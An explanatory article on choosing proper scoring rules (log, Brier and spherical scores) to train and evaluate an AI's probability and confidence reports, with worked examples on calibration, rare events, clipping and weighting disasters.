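# Choosing a proper scoring rule to train and judge an AI's probability reports

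## What a scoring rule is, and the rules compared

Suppose an AI system says there is a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, and the bank does cut them. The answer favored the correct outcome, but so would 60% or 95%, and the outcome alone does not show which probability was best. A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Meteorologists, economists and statisticians have used such rules since the middle of the twentieth century, and AI developers now use them to train and compare models.

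A forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports probability p. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's expected score is the score for p if the event happens, weighted by q, plus the score for p if it does not, weighted by 1 − q. A rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, q, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one.

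Most recent work, including Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), treats a score as a penalty, while much of the older literature treats it as a reward. The log and spherical scores below are rewards, so higher is better, but the Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better.

### Why the absolute error fails

The obvious way to grade a probability is to measure how far it lies from the outcome, |p − y|. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.7. With probability 0.7 the event happens and the error is 1 − p, and with probability 0.3 it does not and the error is p. The expected error is

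0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p.

This expected error falls steadily as p rises, so the best report is 1, which has an expected error of 0.30. The honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best by claiming to be certain of it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the same point in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* about the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes/no event, the linear score is 1 minus the absolute error, and it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

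Squaring the error is enough to fix this. The expected penalty becomes

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The first term is zero only when p = 0.7. The remaining 0.21 comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no report can avoid it. Claiming certainty raises the expected penalty to 0.30. For any belief q, the same algebra gives (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest only at p = q, so the squared error, or Brier score, is strictly proper.

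Some rules are proper but not strictly proper. Accuracy, for example, gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an outcome has probability 0.7 maximizes their expected score by reporting 0.7, but reporting 0.51 or 0.99 does equally well. Training on accuracy therefore cannot teach a model which of those numbers to report.

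### The log, Brier and spherical scores

For a yes/no event the three common rules are:

- Log score: ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not. Its negative is the log loss.
- Brier score: (p − y)².
- Spherical score: p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if the event happens, (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if it does not.

| Report | Outcome | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Spherical score (higher is better) |
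|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | happened | −0.511 | 0.1600 | 0.8321 |
| 0.6 | did not happen | −0.916 | 0.3600 | 0.5547 |
| 0.9 | happened | −0.105 | 0.0100 | 0.9939 |
| 0.9 | did not happen | −2.303 | 0.8100 | 0.1104 |
| 0.99 | happened | −0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.99 | did not happen | −4.605 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 |

Under all three rules, raising a report from 0.9 to 0.99 gains little if the event happens. If it does not happen, the log score falls by another 2.3, while the Brier and spherical scores can get only a little worse. The log score has no lower bound, and a report of exactly 1 for an event that does not happen scores minus infinity. Users of the log score therefore often clip reports before scoring, replacing any report below a set limit, such as 0.001, or above one, such as 0.999, with that limit.

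The sizes of scores in different columns are not comparable, because the units are arbitrary. Doubling a score, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change anyone's best report. It is fairer to compare which of two wrong reports each rule scores better. Suppose events have a true probability of 0.95, and one forecaster always says 0.9 while another always says 0.99. The report of 0.99 is closer to the true probability and has the better expected Brier and spherical scores, but 0.9 has the better expected log score. The two reports have equal expected scores at a true probability of about 0.960 under the log score, 0.945 under Brier and 0.943 under the spherical score. More data would not resolve the disagreement between the rules, since these are already expected values.

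*Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) describes the log score as essentially the only proper rule that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. This distinction matters only when there are three or more possible outcomes, because for a yes/no event the probability of one outcome fixes the other. For example, a forecaster who gave the winning candidate 50% gets the same log score however the other 50% was spread over the losers, but the Brier and spherical scores depend on how it was spread.

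The Brier score is the oldest of the three. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written at the US Weather Bureau, discusses forecasters who could improve their scores by "hedging" or "playing the system", because the formula used to score them was often easier to analyze than the weather. (Hedging now usually means, more narrowly, reporting a probability closer to the middle, or to the base rate, than one believes.) Brier's formula adds the squared differences for every category, rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures in the table.

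The log score dates from 1952, when *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good, 1992) suggested a method for encouraging accurate probability estimates and pointed out a connection with information theory. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. In a letter recalling that paper, McCarthy (1981) describes paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he stated and the weather that followed, where the first problem is to get him to reveal what he actually thinks. The 1956 paper also gave a general description of proper rules, although McCarthy admits in the letter to an error in the case of only two possible weathers. Roby added the spherical score in 1964, and in 1971 Leonard Savage made proper rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

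In *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, Hu and Kash (2025) observe that practitioners still mostly use these early rules, the Brier, log and spherical scores, although there are infinitely many others. They also note that few papers discuss how to choose among them.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

One construction produces all of these rules. Take a convex function G of the probability: a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that never dips below any of its tangents. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some irregular cases, every proper rule for a yes/no event, written as a reward, has the form

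G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens,

G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not,

where G′ is the slope of the curve. The rule is strictly proper when G is strictly convex, that is, when the curve has no straight stretches.

A drawing makes this easier to see. Draw the tangent to the curve at the reported probability p. The height of that line at the right-hand edge, where the probability is 1, is the reward if the event happens. Its height at the left-hand edge is the reward if the event does not happen. A forecaster who believes q expects a weighted average of the two heights, and because the tangent is straight, that average is simply its height at q. No tangent rises above the curve, so the most the forecaster can expect is G(q), and the tangent drawn at q itself reaches it. Honesty is the best policy for that reason alone. The expected loss from a wrong report is the gap at q between the curve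 and the tangent:

G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is (p − q)². For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. Dawid and Musio derive both in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014).

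The gap also shows how each rule treats overconfidence and underconfidence. The next table shows this for an AI that believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.9 or 0.5.

| Rule | Convex function G(p) | Expected loss from saying 0.5 | Expected loss from saying 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.082 | 0.154 |
| Brier (sign reversed) | −p(1 − p) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Spherical | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.054 | 0.033 |

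The Brier score penalizes the two mistakes equally, while the log score penalizes the overconfident report nearly twice as much as the timid one. The spherical score penalizes the timid report more. If we draw each probability p as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p), the expected spherical score is the length of the belief's arrow multiplied by the cosine of the angle between it and the report's arrow. The arrow for the belief, 0.7, is about 22 degrees from the arrow for 0.5 and about 17 degrees from the arrow for 0.9, so the report of 0.5 has the lower expected score.

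A rule's weight function is how sharply G bends at each point, and it determines how much the rule counts each decision threshold. A decision threshold is the probability above which a user should act, given how bad a false alarm would be compared with a miss. Proper rules with weight function t^(α−1)(1−t)^(β−1) make up the beta family, which includes the Brier score at (α, β) = (1, 1) and the log score at (0, 0).

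In all three rules the curve G is symmetric around 0.5, so an error at p loses as much expected score as the matching error at 1 − p. A proper rule doesn't need this symmetry. Perhaps the simplest asymmetric example is G(p) = p³, which gives a report of p a score of 3p² − 2p³ if the event happens and −2p³ if it does not. Reporting p when one believes q then lowers the expected score by (p − q)²(q + 2p). Saying 0.8 when one believes 0.9 loses 0.025, while saying 0.2 when one believes 0.1 loses 0.005, a fifth as much. The honest report is still the only one that maximizes the expected score. Gneiting and Raftery cite Robert Winkler's argument from the 1990s that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately.

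### Calibration, ECE and discrimination

A scoring rule grades each report separately, while calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies across a whole collection of reports. In a well-calibrated collection, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. The usual summary of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the reports by stated probability into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the absolute gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.

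Discrimination is how well the reports rank events that happened above events that did not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher report than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the reports, so halving every report leaves it unchanged, even though this makes well-calibrated reports too low.

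ECE cannot replace a proper score because it can favor a less informative forecaster. In one example, 30 of 100 events happen. The first forecaster knows only this base rate and says 0.3 every time. All the reports fall into one bin, where the stated probability matches the frequency, so the ECE is zero. A second forecaster says 0.8 for 30 of the events, of which 27 happen, and 0.1 for the other 70, of which 3 happen. This forecaster separates the events very well but is slightly too cautious at both ends, so the ECE is 0.07.

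| Forecaster | ECE (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Says 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.061 |

The forecaster who knows nothing about individual events has the better ECE. The second forecaster has a much better Brier score, because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Miscalibration accounts for only about 0.005 of the second forecaster's 0.061, and the rest is uncertainty that remains within the two groups.

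With unlimited data, a fully informed, honest forecaster would also reach an ECE of zero, but would only tie with the forecaster who always reports the base rate. In a finite sample, the honest forecaster can do worse, because chance leaves some gap between the forecasts and the observed frequency in every bin. ECE can even reward lying. If only 60% of the events forecast at 70% have happened so far, a forecaster can bring that bin closer to 70% by reporting 70% for an event that is almost certain to happen.

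Brier noted in 1950 that even a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies does not show how useful forecasts are, because the most useful ones lie near 0 and 1. In a small worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have matched that frequency but scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but the stated probabilities did not match the observed frequencies, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the probability scale. Gneiting and Raftery similarly describe forecasts based on the historical record as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that they are not concentrated enough to distinguish one occasion from another.

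### Training and judging

Scoring rules are used both to train models and to judge finished forecasters. Training adjusts a model to improve its average score over a set of examples. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood, the most popular method of fitting probabilities in statistics and the way developers first train language models to predict text. To judge finished forecasters, we compare their average scores. The comparison is fair only if they all answered the same questions, since some events are much harder to predict than others.

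The choice of rule matters for both training and judging because real forecasts are imperfect. Every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to the true probabilities, so a model with unlimited data and enough flexibility would learn the same forecasts under any of them. Waghmare and Ziegel note that with finite data the rules push a fitted model in different directions. Hu and Kash stress that when none of the forecasts available to a model is exactly right, different rules can select different ones as the best. For the events with a true probability of 0.95, a judge using the log score would rank the forecaster who says 0.9 first, while a judge using Brier would prefer the one who says 0.99. A model that could state only those two numbers would learn to say 0.9 if trained on the log score and 0.99 if trained on Brier.

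The reports also come in two kinds. In a forecast, the AI gives the probability of an event in the world, such as the rate cut in March, and usually has no influence over it. In a confidence report, the AI answers a question and gives the probability that its answer is right. The same formulas apply, with y = 1 for a correct answer, but the AI partly controls the outcome because it chooses the answer. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets a perfect score. For either kind of report, a language model can write the probability as text, which is called verbalized confidence, or researchers can read it from the model's internal outputs.

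How a score is used to train the model depends on this last difference. If the probability is an internal output, a training program can calculate directly how a small change in the model's parameters would change the score. It can't do this for a written "70%" at the end of a page of reasoning, because the model produced it by picking words one after another. Developers then use policy gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that samples outputs, scores them, and makes the better-scored ones more likely. Suppose the model says 60% on one attempt and 90% on another, and the event happens. The 90% attempt gets the better Brier score, so training makes such a report somewhat more likely next time. On similar questions where the event does not happen, training favors the lower report, and over many questions a proper rule makes these effects balance at the honest probability. GRPO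 (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a policy gradient method that compares several outputs sampled for the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and, in its original form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so training favors an output only if it scores above the average for that question.

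## What the mathematics says about probabilities near zero and one

If an AI gives a 0.1% chance to an event with a true probability of 1%, its report is too low by 0.9 percentage points, or a factor of ten. For rare events, the log score depends mainly on the factor, while the Brier and spherical scores depend on the distance in percentage points. The three rules therefore differ most in how they score probabilities near zero and one.

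### The expected loss from a misreport

When the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected loss under the log score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With q = 0.01 and p = 0.001, this comes to

0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.01407.

In the one case out of a hundred where the event happens, the report of 0.1% scores 2.3 worse than a report of 1%. In each of the other 99 cases, it scores better by only 0.009.

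The expected Brier loss is the squared error, here 0.009² = 0.000081. The spherical loss is the length of the arrow for q times 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows for q and p. The arrows for 1% and 0.1% are only about half a degree apart, so the loss is 0.000041.

| True probability | Report | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.00020 | 0.000100 | 0.000141 |
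| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01407 | 0.000081 | 0.000041 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00674 | 0.000081 | 0.000041 |
| 1% | 0% | infinite | 0.000100 | 0.000051 |

Under the Brier score, reporting 0.1% for an event with a 1% chance is a slightly smaller mistake than reporting 51% for heads on a fair coin. It is less than a third as bad under the spherical score, but 70 times as bad under the log score.

These differences add up over a set of questions. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.1% for each of a hundred events whose true probability is 1%, and 60% for heads on a fair coin. The hundred tenfold errors add 0.0081 to the total expected Brier loss, and the coin error adds 0.01. They add 1.41 and 0.02 to the total expected log loss. An insurer who used these reports to set premiums would care far more about the tenfold errors, but someone who acts only when an event is more likely than not might never notice them.

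The weight function explains the pattern. Under any smooth proper rule, the expected loss from a small error is about half the weight function at q, multiplied by the squared error. The weight function is 2 everywhere for Brier, 1/(q(1 − q)) for the log score and 1/(q² + (1 − q)²)^(3/2) for the spherical score. Compared with an equal error at 50%, a tiny error at 1% causes the same loss under Brier, 25 times as much under the log score, and a little over a third as much under the spherical score. The drop from 1% to 0.1% is too large for this approximation because the log score's weight keeps rising as the report falls. The approximation gives a log loss of only 0.004, which is too low.

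A different approximation works better for rare events. If the report is r times the true probability q, the expected log loss is about q(r − 1 − ln r), while the Brier loss is q²(r − 1)². If the event becomes ten times rarer and r stays the same, the log loss falls about tenfold and the Brier loss a hundredfold.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks the Brier score should be abandoned because it can favor a forecaster who calls a possible event impossible. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and one forecaster always says 0 while another always says 25%. Their expected Brier losses exceed that of a forecaster who reports the true probability by 0.01 and 0.0225, so the forecaster who says 0 scores better. The same happens when the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the reports are 0 and 1 in 400. Jewson calls the forecast of zero a "disaster" and recommends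 scoring forecasters by the likelihood, which is the probability they gave to everything that happened. If the events are independent, the logarithm of the likelihood is the total log score.

The likelihood favors the 25% forecast only after the event has happened at least once, although Jewson writes that it does so in every sample. Until then, the forecaster who says 0 has a perfect log score. At a true probability of 10%, about a third of samples of ten contain no event. At 1 in 1,000, more than a third of samples of a thousand contain none.

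Brier's weakness also matters when an AI system looks for something rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image-analysis systems, warns that Brier tends to favor naive systems when one class is much rarer than the other, and suggests log loss as an alternative. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a disease, and a system reports only 0 or 1. If it finds 8 of the 10 and raises 9 false alarms, it makes 11 errors and has a Brier score of 0.011. A system that always reports 0 misses all 10 diseased scans but makes no other errors, so it gets a better score of 0.010.

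### Reports of exactly zero

The log score, unlike the other two, has no lower bound. A single report of 0 for an event that happens therefore makes a forecaster's average log loss infinite, however well they did on other questions. Two forecasters who each make this mistake once get the same average loss, even if one is otherwise excellent and the other is guessing.

The economist Reinhard Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, objected that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities. A theory might describe nearly everything correctly but give probability zero to something that happens once in a million trials. Over a long enough series, the theory would score worse than any theory that avoided zeros, however poor.

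Selten derived the Brier score from four properties, one of which is neutrality, meaning that saying p when the truth is q should add as much to the expected loss as saying q when the truth is p. Without neutrality, if two theories disagree and one is right, the size of the loss depends on which one is right. The log score is not neutral. Saying 1% for an impossible event adds 0.01 to the expected log loss, while saying 0 for an event with a 1% probability makes it infinite. Either error adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss. As Bickel notes in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007), Savage had already shown in 1971 that for a yes/no event only the quadratic (Brier) rule has this symmetry.

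Defenders of the log score reply that a report of zero is a much stronger claim than a report of one in a million. Zero means that the event cannot happen, and a forecaster who follows the laws of probability could never revise it upward, whatever the evidence. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) calls a rule "regular" if it gives a score of minus infinity only to a report of zero for what happened, and notes that such rules discourage strong claims of impossibility. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, points out that Laplace's rule of succession also discourages them. Under that rule, someone who has watched n occasions without seeing the event puts its probability next time at 1/(n + 2), which is never zero.

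Betting gives another argument for the penalty. Consider a gambler who bets all their money each round, dividing it among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Each round multiplies their wealth by the probability they gave to the actual outcome times the odds on it, so the logarithm of their wealth grows with their total log score. If an outcome they gave zero probability happens, they lose everything and have nothing left to bet. *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”* traces the idea of expressing uncertainty through gambling back to Kant.

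The defense is convincing for forecasters who really mean zero. But an AI that reports whole percentages has to choose between 0% and 1% when it believes 0.3%, and an infinite penalty for choosing the nearer number would punish the rounding more than the belief. An unbounded penalty can also make reinforcement learning unstable.

### What clipping costs

Clipping probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 caps the log loss at ln 1,000, or about 6.9, instead of letting it become infinite. The clipped rule is still proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.0002 cannot expect a better score by reporting another number. It is no longer strictly proper, since 0, 0.0002 and 0.001 all get the same score. A user who needs to know whether a risk is one in two thousand or one in a million can't learn this from clipped scores, and training on them doesn't reward a model for distinguishing the two.

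The limit also determines how bad it is to report zero, as the next table shows for an event with a true probability of 1%.

| Lower limit | Largest possible log loss | Expected loss from reporting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.036 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.082 |
| none | infinite | infinite |

With a limit of 0.01, a report of 0 receives no penalty, because clipping changes it to 0.01, which happens to be the true probability. Clipping can also reverse one of Jewson's examples. When the true probability is 1 in 1,000, a report of 1 in 400 gets a better expected log score than a report of 0 if there is no clipping. With a limit of 0.001, the report of 0 scores better, as it does under the Brier score. Two evaluations that both use "the log score" can therefore rank reports about rare events differently if their limits differ. It makes sense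 to set the limit well below the smallest probability that matters to the user, and to state it along with the results.

### Errors of equal size in opposite directions

The earlier comparison of reports of 0.5 and 0.9 for a belief of 0.7 illustrates a general result. Machete proved that when two forecasts of a yes/no event are equally far above and below the true probability, the log score always rates the less certain one better, the spherical score always rates the more certain one better, and the Brier score rates them equally. (If the true probability is exactly 50%, the two forecasts are equally certain and all three rules score them equally.) Here are the expected losses when the true probability is 5%.

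| Report | Log loss | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0413 | 0.0016 | 0.00086 |
| 9% | 0.0115 | 0.0016 | 0.00101 |

The log loss for the overconfident report is more than three times as large. Under the spherical score, the overconfident report does better, but by a much smaller margin.

The log score does not always favor the less certain forecast. If two forecasts are both less certain than the true probability, the more certain one is closer to it and gets the better expected score. An overconfident forecast can also beat an underconfident one if it is close enough to the true probability. In the example, where the true probability is 5%, a report of about 2.4% has the same expected log loss as a report of 9%, although its error is 2.6 points rather than 4. Any report between 2.4% and 5% has a lower expected loss than 9%.

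Machete recommends choosing the rule according to which error does more damage. Underestimating the chance of a drought could leave water companies unprepared, so Machete would use the log score there. Overestimating the chance of extreme inflation could cause panic buying, so Machete would use the spherical score. The spherical score suits this purpose only while extreme inflation is unlikely, because it gives a better expected score to the more extreme of two equally distant reports, whether the true probability is near zero or one. If the true probability rose to 95%, an overestimate of 99% would get a better expected score than an underestimate of 91%. A user who always fears overestimates more than underestimates needs an asymmetric rule.

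### Which rules reward gathering information

So far we have treated the forecaster's belief as fixed. But an AI can often improve its belief by searching longer or running another simulation, which takes time and computing power. Every strictly proper rule rewards reporting the resulting belief honestly, but some give the forecaster more reason to do this extra work.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study this with a coin whose chance of heads, p, is unknown and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An expert can flip the coin as often as they like, at a cost of c per flip. They then report a probability of heads, which the rule scores against one more flip. To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues rescale each one so that an expert who knows nothing and says 50% gets 0, while one who knows p exactly gets 1 on average.

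After n flips, one more flip moves the expert's estimate by roughly √(p(1 − p))/n. The expected gain is half the weight function w(p) times the square of that movement:

w(p) × p(1 − p) / (2n²).

A sensible expert stops when this falls below c, which happens after about √(w(p) × p(1 − p) / (2c)) flips. For the log score, w(p) is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so the two factors cancel and the expert flips a rare-event coin as often as a fair one. Under the other two rules, the expert loses interest much sooner when p is near 0 or 1. If each flip costs a hundred-millionth of a point, the formula gives these numbers:

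| Rule | Flips of a coin with a 50% chance of heads | Flips of a coin with a 1% chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 16,100 | 16,100 |
| Brier | 17,300 | 3,400 |
| Spherical | 18,400 | 2,200 |

The best rule overall depends on how one measures the expert's final error. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) compares the rules by an index proportional to the expected error when each flip costs the expert little. For squared error, the lowest possible index is 0.0718. The log score has an index of 0.0732, Brier 0.0802 and the spherical score 0.0889, so their expected squared errors are about 2%, 12% and 24% above the minimum. A less familiar rule does slightly better than all three, with 0.0723. Its score is −√((1 − p)/p), where p is now the probability reported for what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes more harshly than the log score does.

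The ranking of the rules changes if large errors matter much more than small ones. The log score is close to the best possible rule when errors are raised to the fourth power, and the Brier score is close to the best for the sixteenth. For the 128th power, the spherical score is the best of the four. Such high powers depend almost entirely on the largest errors. Under the harsher rules, these occur for coins near 50%, and the milder rules give the expert more reason to keep flipping those coins.

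These averages understate the differences for rare events, because only one coin in fifty has a chance of heads within a percentage point of 0 or 1. An AI that mostly forecasts disasters would face a very different mix, and the formula for the number of flips suggests that the log score would do better with that mix. Neyman and colleagues leave other mixes of coins to future work.

### How many questions a rare event needs

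All these comparisons use expected scores, but an evaluation has only a limited number of outcomes. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that in a small sample, an observed Brier score can be well above its expected value by chance. The same is true of every scoring rule, and for rare events the samples have to be large.

Suppose one forecaster says 1% for every event in a series, another says 0.1%, and 1% is the truth. A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference in average scores once it reaches two standard errors. The standard error is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question divided by √n, so the number of questions needed is

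n = 4 × (standard deviation / expected difference)².

For the log score, the expected difference is 0.01407 and the standard deviation is 0.230, so n is about 1,070 questions. For the Brier score, the expected difference is 0.000081 and the standard deviation is 0.00179, so n is about 1,960. The log score seems to need a little more than half as many questions as the Brier score.

If the true probability is instead 0.1%, so that the 1% forecast is the wrong one, the Brier score has the advantage. It needs about 200 questions, while the log score needs about 470.

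One forecaster always says 0.1% and the other always says 1%, so only the share of events that happened can affect the comparison. Under any strictly proper rule, the two tie at some observed frequency between 0.1% and 1%, and the rules differ only in where that tie falls. The 1% forecaster scores better above that frequency, and the 0.1% forecaster scores better below it.

| Rule | Frequency at which the forecasts tie | Questions needed if 1% is true | Questions needed if 0.1% is true |
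|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.39% | 1,070 | 470 |
| Brier | 0.55% | 1,960 | 200 |
| Spherical | 0.55% | 1,970 | 200 |

With the Brier score, the tie falls halfway between the two forecasts. With the log score it falls lower, closer to 0.1% than to 1%, so detecting a forecast that is too low takes fewer questions than with Brier, and detecting one that is too high takes more. The same is true when the true probability is 1% and the wrong forecast is 10%, where the formula gives about 45 questions for the log score and 20 for Brier. The rule of thumb is crude for samples this small. With 200 questions and a true probability of 0.1%, about four samples in five contain no event.

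With 1,070 questions and a true probability of 1%, the log score ranks the wrong forecaster first 1.8% of the time, and the Brier score does so 4.4% of the time. If the true probability is 0.1%, the error rates are about 0.5% for the log score and 0.1% for Brier. The log score makes fewer mistakes in total across the two cases because a difference in total log scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the link between the total log score and the joint probability of the outcomes.

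Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), when one of two fully specified forecasts is true, no test with the same rate of false alarms detects the wrong one more often than a test based on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the lemma to explain why the ordinary log score did so well in their simulations. The guarantee does not hold when both forecasts are wrong, and in one such simulation a test based on a relative of the Brier score detected the better forecast more often than one based on the log score.

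Under any of these rules, the number of questions needed grows quickly as events become rarer. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% with the log score takes about 10,800 questions when the true probability is 0.1%. This figure assumes the questions are independent. We would learn much less from a thousand questions about banks failing in the same financial crisis than from a thousand unrelated ones.

### Scoring only the disasters

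With so few events, people may judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened. A forecaster then does best by predicting disaster every time, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. They mention the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, although Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

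Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible disasters happen. An honest forecaster gives each one a 1% chance, and an alarmist gives each one 90%. On the ten disasters alone, the average log loss is 0.11 for the alarmist and 4.6 for the honest forecaster. On all 1,000 cases, it is 2.28 for the alarmist and 0.06 for the honest forecaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the alarmist's incentive: if the predicted disaster doesn't occur, nobody evaluates the forecast, and if it does, the forecaster looks prescient.

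Lerch and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation with 10,000 observations of a continuous quantity. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each observation. Another, the "extremist," had the same information but shifted every forecast upward by 2.5 standard deviations of the quantity. A third knew only the long-run distribution.

| Forecaster | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, highest 5% of outcomes only |
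|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst of the three over all cases but the best on the extreme ones. This happens only when the outcomes are hard to predict, because if the fully informed forecaster can predict most extremes, they score best on those cases too.

Real forecasts show a similar reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. One quarter ahead, a model with parameters and volatility that changed over time had a lower log loss than a simpler baseline (0.83 against 1.04). Scored only on the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total, the baseline appeared better (1.63 against 2.02). For inflation, scoring only the extreme quarters made all four models seem worse at forecasting the current quarter than at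 forecasting a year ahead, which is hard to believe.

A milder version of the practice keeps all the cases but gives the disasters more weight. This also breaks properness. Suppose a proper score counts k times as much when the event happens. A forecaster who believes q then does best by reporting

kq / (kq + 1 − q).

With k = 10, someone who believes 1% should report 9.2%. As k grows, the best report approaches 100%, which is what it would be if only the disasters counted. Lerch and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan, give the general result that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Similarly, a developer who repeats the rare positive examples ten times in the training data teaches the model the inflated probability.

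A weighted rule can stay proper by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. Suppose an AI forecasts a river's height as a full probability distribution, which implies a probability that the river will stay below each possible height. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score applies the Brier score to each of these yes/no forecasts and gives more weight to the heights that matter, such as those above the flood barrier. The same weights apply every day, whether or not the river floods, so a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of a flood scores better when one happens but worse on all other days.

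The censored likelihood score does the same for the log score. If the river rises above the barrier, the penalty is the ordinary log loss for the exact height. If it doesn't, the penalty is the log loss for the whole range below the barrier. An alarmist who gave a flood a 90% chance receives a penalty of −ln 0.1, or 2.3, on every dry day. In the simulation, the fully informed forecaster ranked first under this score with 0.16 and the extremist last with 2.2, even though the score concentrates on the same extreme outcomes as before.

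For a single yes/no event, the only way to emphasize rare disasters and keep the scoring rule proper is to use a weight function that counts errors at low probabilities more, as the log score does. Such an event has no range of outcome sizes to choose from.

Weighted rules do not make up for missing data. Lerch and colleagues tested them on samples of 100 observations from a distribution in which very high values were more common than under a normal distribution. They compared a normal forecast with an even mixture of the normal and true distributions, which was closer to the truth. As they moved the emphasis to higher values, the tests stopped favoring the mixture, and two of the three weighted rules increasingly favored the normal forecast. When no observation reaches the region of interest, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast put there, and the one that put less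 wins. Yes/no questions have the same problem under every strictly proper rule. If none of the disasters happens, the forecaster who gave the lowest probabilities comes first, whether or not those probabilities were right.

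## What decision theory says: each score as an average over decisions

The weight function describes how sharply a curve bends and how heavily a rule penalizes small errors. It also describes how much importance the rule gives to forecast users who act once the probability reaches 2%, 50% or any other threshold. The simplest case is one user with one decision.

### From costs to a threshold

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her payoff is −1 in rain and −2 on a dry day. If she leaves it at home, her payoff is −4 in rain and 0 on a dry day. When the probability of rain is q, her expected payoff is q − 2 with the umbrella and −4q without it. Taking the umbrella is better when q is above her decision threshold of 0.4.

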